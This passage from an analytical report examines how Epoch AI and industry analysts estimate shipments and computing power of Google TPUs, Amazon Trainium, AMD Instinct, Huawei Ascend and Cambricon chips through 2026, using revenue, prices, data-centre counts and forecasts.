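That is why a revision in January 2026 raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but the number of chips by only 5.28% and their total cost by only 2.73%. After feedback from experts, Epoch AI assumed faster transitions between generations, with production of the v5e ending at the close of 2024 and the v6e dominant by the first quarter of 2025. It also gave the v5p a larger share of 2024 production and lowered its range for Broadcom's margin from 50–70% to 50–65%, with a bigger cut for fiscal 2023.

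The cost barely changed because it depends on Broadcom's revenue, which the revision did not alter. The chip count rose only slightly because two changes largely offset each other. Lower margins make chips cheaper, so the same money buys more of them, about 6% more if the midpoint of the margin range falls from 60% to 57.5%. Shifting spending from the v5e to the more expensive v5p and v6e reduces the count. Both changes raise total computing power, and the average TPU became 29% more powerful.

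The 36% is a fair indication of how much the TPU total depends on expert opinion about production schedules. This dependence also matters for comparisons between companies, because Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 and attributes this lead to TPUs.

### The third quarter of 2026

The newest estimate is Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, published by Epoch AI on 4 November 2026. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second, and their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e. This implies that Broadcom shipped about 485,000 chips totaling 1 million H100e in the second quarter, so average computing power per chip rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e.

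These numbers can be checked against Broadcom's accounts. XPUs brought in 73% of its $16.7 billion of AI revenue, or $12.2 billion. If TPUs made up 78% of that, the share HSBC forecast for Google, they brought in about $9.5 billion. At $12,000 each, that would be about 790,000 v7s, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. The remaining $2.7 billion would have come from other customers' chips, including OpenAI's.

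The match shows that the parts fit together, but it is not independent confirmation, since Epoch AI's method relies on the same revenue and the same price. Varying one input at a time shows how much room there is:

| Input | Range | Effect on the count, top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| TPU share of XPU revenue | 78% to 90% | 15% |
| Production cost of a v7 | $4,600 to $5,500 | 20% |
| Broadcom's margin | 50% to 65% | 43% |

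With the margin alone at either end of its range, the same revenue gives between 660,000 and 940,000 chips.

The calculation also assumes that "Q3" means Broadcom's fiscal quarter, from May to early August. Broadcom's AI revenue rose by 54% between its second and third fiscal quarters, which is consistent with a 65% rise in TPUs. If Epoch AI meant July to September, about two thirds of the period would fall in the following fiscal quarter. Based on Broadcom's forecast, AI revenue for those months would be about $20 billion, and 800,000 v7s would account for only 65% of XPU revenue.

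An average of 2.5 H100e is slightly more than a v7's 2.33, so the total probably includes some newer chips. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i during its third fiscal quarter. Sources conflict on whether an 8i is worth 2.6 or 5.1 H100e. To raise the average to 2.5, 8i chips would need to be only 6% of the total at the higher value but about three quarters of it at the lower, which is implausible for a chip that had just entered production. Epoch AI may therefore have used the higher value, though rounding could also explain the difference between 2.33 and 2.5.

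That question will soon matter much more, because Broadcom expects to ship the 8i to Google in high volume in its fourth fiscal quarter. The two ratings differ by about 1.3 million H100e for every 500,000 chips. Tan said the 8i performs comparably to Nvidia's Rubin, but Rubin counts as 8.8 H100e, so he can't have meant peak 8-bit speed.

### When other companies buy TPUs

Google is no longer the only buyer of TPUs. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google would start selling TPU systems to outside customers and that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. In December 2025, Tan identified Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion TPU order, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By mid-2026, Broadcom was delivering the v7 in high volume to Anthropic and Google.

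The formula's third term now needs care because Google's share of XPU revenue no longer equals the TPU share. Anthropic counts as a separate Broadcom customer, and Tan expects it to be the largest XPU customer in 2027. Subtracting revenue from Anthropic along with that from OpenAI and Meta would leave out a large part of the TPUs.

The price per TPU is also higher when Broadcom sells finished racks, because a rack contains much more than chips. In *The Fab visualizations*, the first phase of Anthropic's deal consists of 400,000 TPUs that Broadcom delivers in finished racks for $10 billion, or $25,000 per TPU. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of about $12,000 for a v7, so dividing the $10 billion by $12,000 would give 830,000 TPUs instead of 400,000. Before Broadcom named the buyer, it had described the order as one for "AI racks", according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*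 (2025).

It is unclear how much of a rack's price Broadcom counts as XPU revenue. If 200,000 of the 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter went to Anthropic at $25,000 each, and Google bought the rest at $12,000 each, the total would be $12.2 billion. That is all of Broadcom's XPU revenue for the quarter, which leaves none for OpenAI's chips. So if Broadcom counts the full price of racks as XPU revenue and many racks went to Anthropic, the estimate of 800,000 is too high.

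Some TPUs also generate revenue for both Broadcom and Alphabet, Google's parent. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet recorded its first revenue from TPU systems delivered to customers' own data centres (Duprey, 2026, *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*). Alphabet expects most of the revenue from these contracts in 2027. Broadcom's revenue already includes any chips it supplied for these systems, so adding TPUs inferred from Alphabet's sales to a count based on Broadcom's revenue would count those chips twice.

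According to the same account of Anthropic's deal, Anthropic rents another 600,000 TPUs through Google Cloud, and Google still owns them. Epoch AI attributed all TPUs to Google in its estimates up to the end of 2025 and plans to revisit this for later quarters. It also intends to base its cost figures on the average price paid by all TPU customers instead of the price Google pays, but neither change would affect the number of chips.

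### TPUs that Broadcom does not supply

The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek joined the TPU programme in December 2025 and ended Broadcom's exclusive role, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*. MediaTek's TPUs bring Broadcom no XPU revenue, so a count based on Broadcom's accounts misses them.

Reports differ on which chip is MediaTek's. Tan said that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t. But Counterpoint Research, in *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027*, expected Broadcom to lead on the chip code-named Sunfish, which StorageReview identifies as the 8t. Tan's statement is more recent and comes from the supplier. An estimator who followed Counterpoint's division would assign Broadcom's revenue to the wrong chip, which has a different cost and H100e value.

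MediaTek's volumes were probably small in 2026. Counterpoint Research forecasts that MediaTek's shipments of custom AI chips will grow more than tenfold from 2026 to 2028, to almost 5 million, which implies fewer than 500,000 in 2026. By 2028, omitting MediaTek from the count could be a serious error.

An estimator also could not apply the Broadcom calculation unchanged to MediaTek's accounts. Broadcom sells Google a finished chip, but Counterpoint Research describes the MediaTek arrangement as "disaggregated", which presumably means that Google buys some of the components itself. MediaTek's revenue per TPU would then be well below the full cost of the chip, so dividing its revenue by a full chip price would give far too few TPUs.

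### Analysts' forecasts

Several analysts publish forecasts of TPU volumes. They disagree by a factor of two or more for 2026 and 2027.

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF Securities | 4.5 million | 8.8 million | – |
| UBS | 3.7 million | – | – |
| Forecasts cited by Jon Peddie | about 4 million | 5 million | 7 million |
| Expert interviewed by Third Bridge | 2–3 million | 3–4 million | – |
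| Fubon | – | – | 12–15 million (v9 only) |

The GF Securities numbers come from Duprey and the UBS forecast from MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026). Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, notes that forecasts for 2026 had doubled from about 2 million. Third Bridge, which interviews industry experts for investors, gives the number of chips Google will deploy, which lags behind production. The Fubon figure, from TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026), covers a ninth-generation chip with four compute dies, so a reader needs to check that it counts packages rather than dies.

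GF Securities also published figures for earlier years, including 2.76 million TPUs in 2024 and 2.85 million in 2025. Dividing Epoch AI's spending estimates by these figures gives average prices of about $2,600 and $4,300, close to the median prices of the v5e and the v6e. Spending rose by about two thirds while the number of chips hardly grew, because Google had moved to more expensive chips.

For 2026, the revenue method supports the lower half of the forecasts. Broadcom's AI revenue for the calendar year would be about $66 billion if November and December match the daily rate forecast for the previous quarter. If XPUs make up 70% of that revenue and TPUs make up 78% of XPU revenue, TPUs would bring in $36 billion, which is about 3 million chips at $12,000 each. MediaTek might add 400,000, the number of v8x chips (code-named Zebrafish) that the investor newsletter FundaAI projected for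 2026.

That total of 3.4 million is close to the UBS forecast. GF Securities' 4.5 million would require an average Broadcom price of about $8,900, which is below Epoch AI's range for the v7. The average could be that low if the $8,000 estimate for the v7 is about right, or if Google was still buying many cheaper v6e chips. Much of the disagreement over how many TPUs exist therefore comes from different estimates of their price.

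## Amazon Trainium: from a company statement and data centres to a count

Unlike TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips have no selling price for analysts to estimate, because Amazon puts them in its own data centres and rents them out through AWS. No supplier like Broadcom reports revenue from them either. Epoch AI therefore extrapolated from two large data centres, and its first estimate was almost 80% too high.

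### The estimate from two data centres

Project Rainier is a group of data centres that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI tracks two of them, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi, using satellite images and Amazon's public statements. Both probably use only Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip of 2025, though Amazon has confirmed this for New Carlisle but not for Madison.

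The first estimate, from January 2026, is in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* by You, Somala and Edelman. It put 1 million chips at New Carlisle and about 300,000 at Madison, and assumed that the two sites held roughly half of all Trainium2 chips, which implies a total of about 2.6 million. Epoch AI published 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million.

The two sites could not hold all the Trainium chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before either site opened, was about 15% of what it would be at the end of the year, and Amazon also ran its own services on the chips. But the sites had to hold a large part of the total. AWS's revenue from Trainium2 grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after New Carlisle came online, so 60% of that quarter's revenue was new. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside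 user and used more of the chips than Amazon did. This evidence suggests that the sites held more than half of the chips, and a share of 60% would have given a total of 2.2 million.

Epoch AI's later methodology splits the share into two parts:

total = chips at the two sites ÷ Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

| Input | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
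| Chips at New Carlisle, late December 2025 | 714,000 | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Chips at Madison | 320,000 | 190,000 to 540,000 |
| Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 | – | 70% to 85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | – | 60% to 90% |

With both shares at their midpoints, the formula gives 1,034,000 ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. That range contains the true figure, but this is weak support for the method, because Epoch AI presented the model alongside Amazon's total. The range Epoch AI published in January, before anyone outside Amazon knew the total, did not contain the true figure.

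### Amazon's number

On 5 February 2026 Amazon (2026) announced that Trainium2 had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI adopted this figure on 23 March, which lowered its Trainium2 total from 1.68 million H100e to 0.94 million, at about 0.67 H100e per chip. The reduction of 0.74 million H100e is under 4% of the world total of 20 million, but slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the Huawei Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025.

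Even this number is imprecise. On the earnings call that day, chief executive Andy Jassy spoke of "over 1.4 million" chips, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI reasons that he would have given a higher number if the total had reached 1.5 million.

The meaning of "landed" matters more. Converge Digest reported the chips as "deployed". Epoch AI also leans towards "operational", because Amazon said in the same sentence that customers had taken up all the capacity. But later, in April, Amazon (2026) reported that it had "landed" 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months and that it would "deploy" a million Nvidia GPUs starting in 2026. The different verbs suggest that landed chips are ones Amazon has received, but not necessarily deployed.

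The two readings give different totals for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Amazon was receiving roughly 3,900 Trainium2 chips a day by then. If it had received 1.4 million by 5 February, it had received about 1.26 million by 31 December. If 1.4 million were already running by 5 February, and chips take a quarter to come online, it had received about 1.6 million by 31 December. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way.

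### Which premise failed

Given Amazon's total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, the formula can be solved for Anthropic's share. The next table shows the result for three New Carlisle figures, with 320,000 chips for Madison added to each.

| Chips at New Carlisle | Chips at both sites | Anthropic's share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (January estimate) | 1.32 million | 111% to 135% |
| 714,000 (later estimate) | 1.03 million | 87% to 106% |
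| 500,000 (Amazon, February 2026) | 0.82 million | 69% to 84% |

The January figure for New Carlisle cannot be right if the other premises hold. It relied on Amazon's plan to have 1 million chips running there by the end of 2025. Epoch AI (2026) now estimates that the site had about 470,000 H100e in late December and did not reach 690,000 H100e, or roughly 1 million Trainium2, until late March. You et al. had argued that Amazon must already have bought the chips, since buying comes before installing. But if the 1.4 million had included those chips, only about 80,000 would have been left for every other use.

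The later figure of 714,000 can be right only if Anthropic had nearly all the Trainium2 chips in existence. That is hard to believe, because Amazon also said that Trainium2 ran most of the work on Bedrock, its service for running AI models from many developers.

Amazon's figure of "500,000+" is easily consistent with the other premises. But it is a minimum and may have been out of date, since Amazon had already said in October that New Carlisle had nearly 500,000 chips. The true number was probably between 500,000 and 714,000. The main error is therefore most likely in the count of chips at New Carlisle, even though satellite images and company statements made that count look like the firmest part of the argument. The shares can be kept, although they were guesses.

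In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be produced that year. You and colleagues wrote that this "now looks like an underestimate", because they believed the two sites already held 1.3 million. Epoch AI's current estimate of 2025 deliveries is 1.1 million.

### Spreading the total over time

Amazon published one cumulative number, so Epoch AI derived the quarterly figures by measuring the bars in a SemiAnalysis chart of relative production. The chart implies that Amazon's suppliers made about four times as many Trainium2 chips in 2025 as in 2024, so 2024 accounts for about a fifth of the two-year total. It also implies that they made 40 to 45% of the 2025 chips in the first half of the year.

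| Period | January 2026 estimate | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 850,000 | 450,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,150,000 | 650,000 |
| Total | 2.5 million | 1.4 million |

Deliveries are probably smoother than production, so Epoch AI suggests assuming a constant growth rate of 11 to 22% a quarter instead of copying the chart. Growth of about 20% reproduces its half-year totals, with deliveries of roughly 205,000, 245,000, 295,000 and 355,000 chips over the four quarters of 2025. The steady growth is an assumption, so these figures aren't evidence about any single quarter.

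The current split also conflicts with the data centre estimates. Under the split, Amazon had received 750,000 Trainium2 chips by the end of June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the two Rainier sites had 750,000 chips online by then. If both figures were right, every Trainium2 would have been running at those two sites, with none in Anthropic's older capacity, in Amazon's own services or waiting for installation. Either deliveries came earlier than the split assumes or the sites held fewer chips than estimated.

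### What a Trainium2 costs

SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or roughly $6,000 per H100e. That is far below the price of an Nvidia GPU, though Nvidia's price includes its profit. Epoch AI finds the estimate plausible, since the more complex B200 costs only about $6,000 to make. Amazon also does much of the design in-house and leaves its outside partners much less profit than Google leaves Broadcom.

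The 1.1 million Trainium chips delivered in 2025 would have cost about $4.4 billion, or 3% of the $131.8 billion that Amazon spent on property and equipment that year. Amazon could have bought twice as many without visibly changing that total, so its capital spending can't be used to estimate the number of chips.

### Trainium1 and Inferentia

The evidence on Amazon's older chips is much worse. In SemiAnalysis's chart, the combined 2024 output of Trainium1 and Inferentia is about 14% of Trainium2 production over two years, or about 200,000 chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds in 2024. Subtracting 300,000 Trainium2 chips leaves 1 million older ones, five times the SemiAnalysis figure.

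Epoch AI does not know how Omdia divided its total between models, so it gives the whole range. The very bottom of that range, 200,000 chips, seems less likely because Amazon was running its shopping chatbot, Rufus, on 80,000 Trainium1 chips in the summer of 2024. That would be 40% of the total for a single product, though some of those chips may have dated from earlier years.

Sources also disagree about the older chips' speed, rating them at 0.10 or 0.19 H100e each. Together, the two uncertainties give a range of 20,000 to 190,000 H100e. Even the high figure would be less than a fifth of Amazon's total, so this gap affects the chip count much more than the estimate of computing power. Epoch AI does not estimate Amazon's chips from before 2024.

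### Trainium3 and the 2026 count

Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its revised figures and acknowledged that the total might therefore be too low. Morgan Stanley had forecast that about 180,000 Trainium3 chips would be produced in 2025, which would have added 229,000 H100e. Leaving them out of the 2025 total now looks right, because Jassy said in April that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026" (Amazon, 2026), although AWS had made it generally available in December 2025.

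The omission is serious for 2026. Amazon has not published a count of Trainium3 chips. It reports revenue run rates, which are recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for a chip business that also includes Graviton, its general-purpose processor.

| Announced in | Run rate | Products named |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | over $10 billion | Trainium, Graviton |
| April 2026 | over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton, Nitro |
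| July 2026 | over $25 billion | "chips business" |

Part of the apparent doubling between February and April came from Amazon adding Nitro, the chips that handle networking and security in its servers, to the total. Jassy put the quarter's growth at nearly 40%. According to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*, Trainium and Graviton were each multibillion-dollar businesses in February, so Trainium's part of the $10 billion could have been about $2 billion to $8 billion. That range is not enough to estimate the number of chips, which would require a narrower figure and a typical rental price. Amazon's July results (Amazon, 2026), which gave the $25 billion figure, do not include a chip count either.

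Amazon's remarks about physical chips are more useful. In April it reported receiving 2.1 million AI chips over 12 months, more than half of them Trainium, which means at least 1.05 million Trainium chips. Epoch AI's split places about 900,000 of these between April and December 2025, so at least 150,000 more must have arrived in early 2026, counting Trainium2 and Trainium3 together.

In October, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is 2.25 million a year, or about 560,000 a quarter, counting every maker's chips. Nvidia expects Amazon to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, or about 250,000 a quarter. Subtracting those leaves roughly 310,000 Trainium chips a quarter, or fewer if the million GPUs announced in the spring are in addition to those 2 million.

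At that rate Amazon would add about 1.2 million Trainium chips a year, hardly more than in 2025. Those chips would provide 0.8 million H100e if they were all Trainium2 and 1.6 million if they were all Trainium3. The second figure is probably closer, because Jassy described Trainium2 as largely sold out in April.

The data centres give a rough check. Epoch AI put New Carlisle and Madison at a combined 680,000 H100e at the end of 2025. It expected those two sites and a third, in Ridgeland, to reach a total of 1.5 million by September 2026, an increase of 820,000. Installing 310,000 chips a quarter for three quarters would add between 0.6 million and 1.2 million H100e, so the two estimates are compatible. However, part of the 1.5 million is a projection, and New Carlisle has already missed one target date by about three months.

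Amazon's customer announcements are about later years. OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic can take up to five gigawatts of current and future generations. Jassy put total revenue commitments for Trainium at more than $225 billion. Amazon therefore has buyers for far more chips than it has installed, but the contracts don't show how many it has made.

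The method may soon have to change. Jassy said on a call in October that Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, according to the Chinese-language account *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Analysts could then learn what buyers pay for a Trainium, as they do for Nvidia's GPUs, but a count of the chips AWS installs would no longer include every Trainium in use.

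## AMD, Huawei, Cambricon and the chips left out

Outsiders can learn the market prices of AMD's AI chips, the Instinct GPUs, as they can for Nvidia's. But they usually lack the Instinct revenue to divide by those prices, because AMD reports a single figure for its data centre segment, which also includes EPYC server processors, and rarely gives the split.

### AMD

Epoch AI infers the split from two statements. AMD said that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that quarterly revenue from the MI300 series first passed $1 billion in the second quarter, which was about 36% of the segment's revenue. Epoch AI chose steadily rising shares for the other quarters so that the year would add up to $5 billion.

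| Quarter | Data centre revenue | Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | 36% | over $1 billion (disclosed) |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
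| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion |

AMD gave both anchors as minimums, so the 2024 estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. The 2025 estimates have no anchor. Epoch AI lowered the share for the first half of the year because customers showed little interest in the MI325X and US export rules blocked the MI308, AMD's version for China, which led to an $800 million charge. It raised the share again when the MI350 series arrived. Its text gives 35–50% for the third quarter, slightly lower than its table.

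Dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips sold. Epoch AI estimates prices of $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X, $22,000 to $25,000 for the MI350X and $25,000 to $30,000 for the MI355X. The 2024 calculation first subtracts about $0.3 billion for the 44,500 MI300A chips in El Capitan, a US supercomputer. If the remaining $4.7 billion came from MI300Xs, AMD sold between 313,000 and 470,000 of them, or 413,000 to 620,000 H100e. The bank Citi estimated that Microsoft paid about $10,000 per chip, which supports the higher count.

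Mistakes in the revenue split change the shipment estimate more for AMD than they would for Nvidia, because AMD's chips were much cheaper for their rated speed. An MI300X at $12,500 cost about $9,500 per H100e, a third of the price Epoch AI assumes for an H100 in 2024. Attributing $1 billion of revenue to Instinct instead of EPYC therefore adds about 106,000 H100e, whereas an extra $1 billion of H100 sales adds 35,000.

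AMD was selling about 226,000 H100e a quarter by the end of 2025, or 5% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*.

#### The 2026 results and the MI450

AMD's 2026 results show rapid growth but provide no new anchor for shipment estimates. AMD (2026) reported that data centres made up 58% of company revenue in the second quarter, which implies about $6.7 billion. Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026) reports third-quarter data centre revenue of $8.5 billion, up 97% from a year earlier. AMD launched the MI450 series that quarter and began shipping Helios, its first complete AI rack.

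Su said that server sales had more than doubled. Since the whole segment grew by 97%, Instinct must have grown by less than 97%. EPYC brought in roughly $2.0 billion to $2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and so at least $4.1 billion to $5.6 billion a year later. That leaves at most $2.9 billion to $4.5 billion for Instinct.

The larger jump should come in the fourth quarter, when AMD expects data centre revenue to grow by about 50%, to roughly $12.8 billion. If server sales held steady, Instinct would bring in $7.2 billion to $8.7 billion. At the price of an MI355X, that would be 240,000 to 350,000 GPUs.

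The true number is probably lower, because server sales are still rising, the MI450 presumably costs more than its predecessor, and the price of a Helios rack covers much more than GPUs. However, dividing AMD's revenue by the invoice price would miss some chips. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)* notes that AMD has given some of its biggest customers rights to receive its shares, and accounting rules generally require a seller to subtract the value of such shares from its revenue.

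Customers' plans give only a rough sense of scale. Oracle plans a first deployment of 50,000 MI450s, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. OpenAI was due to start installing its first gigawatt of AMD hardware in the second half of 2026, but estimators cannot work out from a start date how many chips AMD had delivered by December.

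### Huawei

For Huawei, Epoch AI compares outside estimates and chooses among them. The estimates for 2024 mostly agreed. The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000 Ascend 910B chips, and both SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein estimated 450,000, though the Financial Times reported only 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 of the newer 910C. Epoch AI settled on 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs, which equal about 180,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 130,000 to 240,000.

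Estimates for 2025 differ much more. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 Ascend chips in total, while the research firm IDC counted about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The last column of the table below converts each estimate at about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
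|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 556,000 |
| IDC | – | – | 812,000 | – |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 392,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 70,000–154,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI followed SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because it was far more detailed than the figures the press attributed to others. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei in 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's estimate falls below that range because it includes far fewer 910Cs, even though its total chip count is only an eighth lower than Epoch AI's. The interval therefore covers uncertainty about chip specifications and the counts Epoch AI favoured, but not the full disagreement between analysts.

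#### Why the Commerce Department's figure is so low

Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips that China made without foreign parts. That would probably exclude most Ascends. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect. If so, the figures of 200,000 and 800,000 could both be correct.

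The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, but Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's figures were already close to 800,000.

Huawei's reported revenue makes 200,000 chips implausible as a total but does not confirm 800,000. Its AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That works out to $37,500 per chip for 200,000 chips, more than Nvidia charged for an H100, or about $9,400 per chip for 800,000. At $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's newer 950DT, the revenue would equal sales of 375,000 chips. Huawei may also keep some chips for its own cloud business, and those would bring in no sales revenue.

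IDC's agreement with Epoch AI is also weaker support than it looks, because IDC seems to count a wider range of products. IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards to China in 2025, though Nvidia sold only about 400,000 H20s in the quarter before the US stopped H20 exports that April.

#### Huawei in 2026

Epoch AI made its own estimate of Huawei's 2026 output based on the supply of memory, which it considers the main limit on production. The median is 1.5 million chips.

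| Chip | Units | Memory | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | | about 880,000 |

Huawei would ship 88% more chips than the year before but only 66% more computing power. The new 950 has about half the 8-bit rate of an H100, which is lower than the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the processor dies so that a larger share of those SMIC makes would work. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

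The 910C row shows how such an estimate works. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stockpiled memory stacks, which hold 16 GB each:

- Huawei's share: 10.4 million stacks, or 166 million GB.
- Memory already used: 300,000 910Bs at 64 GB and 610,000 910Cs at 128 GB need 97 million GB. One chip in five fails in packaging, so Huawei used up about 122 million GB.
- Memory left: about 45 million GB, enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

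Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips for memory smuggled in 2025, an estimate it calls highly speculative because it inferred the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors. The stockpile calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions, because it subtracts one large number from another. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the stockpile would support about 150,000 working 910Cs instead of 280,000.

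Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, that Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 volume. The two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's reported target of 750,000 950PRs. They also differ on the mix of chips. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026), summarising the same report, gives about 750,000 for the whole 950 series, while Epoch AI estimates 1.07 million. If the rest of the 1.5 million were all 910Cs, the total would be about 970,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's memory estimate would not support that many 910Cs.

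The shipping schedule could reduce the number of chips that customers receive by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware reported that full-scale 950PR shipments would begin in the second half of 2026, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter.

Huawei's public remarks add little. In autumn 2026 its chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia's sales there had collapsed by then, so the comparison doesn't give a useful minimum for Huawei's sales.

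### Cambricon

Cambricon is a much smaller company but publishes more. Epoch AI uses its 2025 annual report to separate the Siyuan 590 from the company's small "edge" chips in four steps:

1. Cambricon made 127,673 chips in 2025, 409.84% more than in 2024, so it made 25,042 in 2024. Epoch AI treats all of these as Siyuan 590s.
2. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, 201.57% more than in 2024, so it sold about 38,943 in 2024. Subtracting the 590s leaves about 13,900 edge chips.
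3. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip. At the same price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 came from about 7,200 chips.
4. Subtracting those from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s sold in 2025.

The second step subtracts a production figure from a sales figure. Cambricon may have sold some older chips from stock in 2024, in which case fewer of the 13,900 were edge chips. But outside evidence supports the figure of 25,000 Siyuan 590s. Independent estimates put shipments at 25,000 to 26,000, and ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000, or 80%. That share is close to the 79.1% of revenue that came from Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance.

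An error in the price of edge chips has little effect on the 2025 result. If they sold for half as much as Epoch AI calculates, there would have been 14,400 of them and about 103,000 Siyuan 590s, which is less than 7% below Epoch AI's figure for the 590. IDC's count of 116,000 Cambricon chips is 5% higher than Epoch AI's.

Dividing Cambricon's 6.48 billion yuan of cloud revenue by 110,200 chips gives about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per chip, up from 46,560 yuan (about $6,400) in 2024. Epoch AI suggests the price rose because ByteDance had received a discount as the first major buyer of an unproven chip, and because demand increased after the US blocked H20 exports. Cloud revenue also includes complete servers, so the price of a bare chip may be lower. At 0.26 H100e per chip, buyers paid about $33,000 per H100e, more than an H100 cost in 2025.

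Bloomberg reported that Cambricon's target for 2026 was 500,000 chips. At most 300,000 of those would be Siyuan 590s or the newer 690, so 300,000 is the better figure to compare with the 110,000 sold in 2025. Cambricon may not reach even that. In *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), TrendForce warned that competition for SMIC's production lines could sharply limit the increase. However, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis considered SMIC's capacity ample for millions of Ascend dies. Cambricon's 2025 sales amount to only about 29,000 H100e.

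### The chips left out

Epoch AI counts six chip designers and believes that AI chips from all others provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on limited research into individual companies, industry estimates, component supplies, and the reasoning that it would have heard of any other maker as large as AMD. That last argument is weaker for Meta and Microsoft, which design chips for their own data centres, than for companies that sell chips widely.

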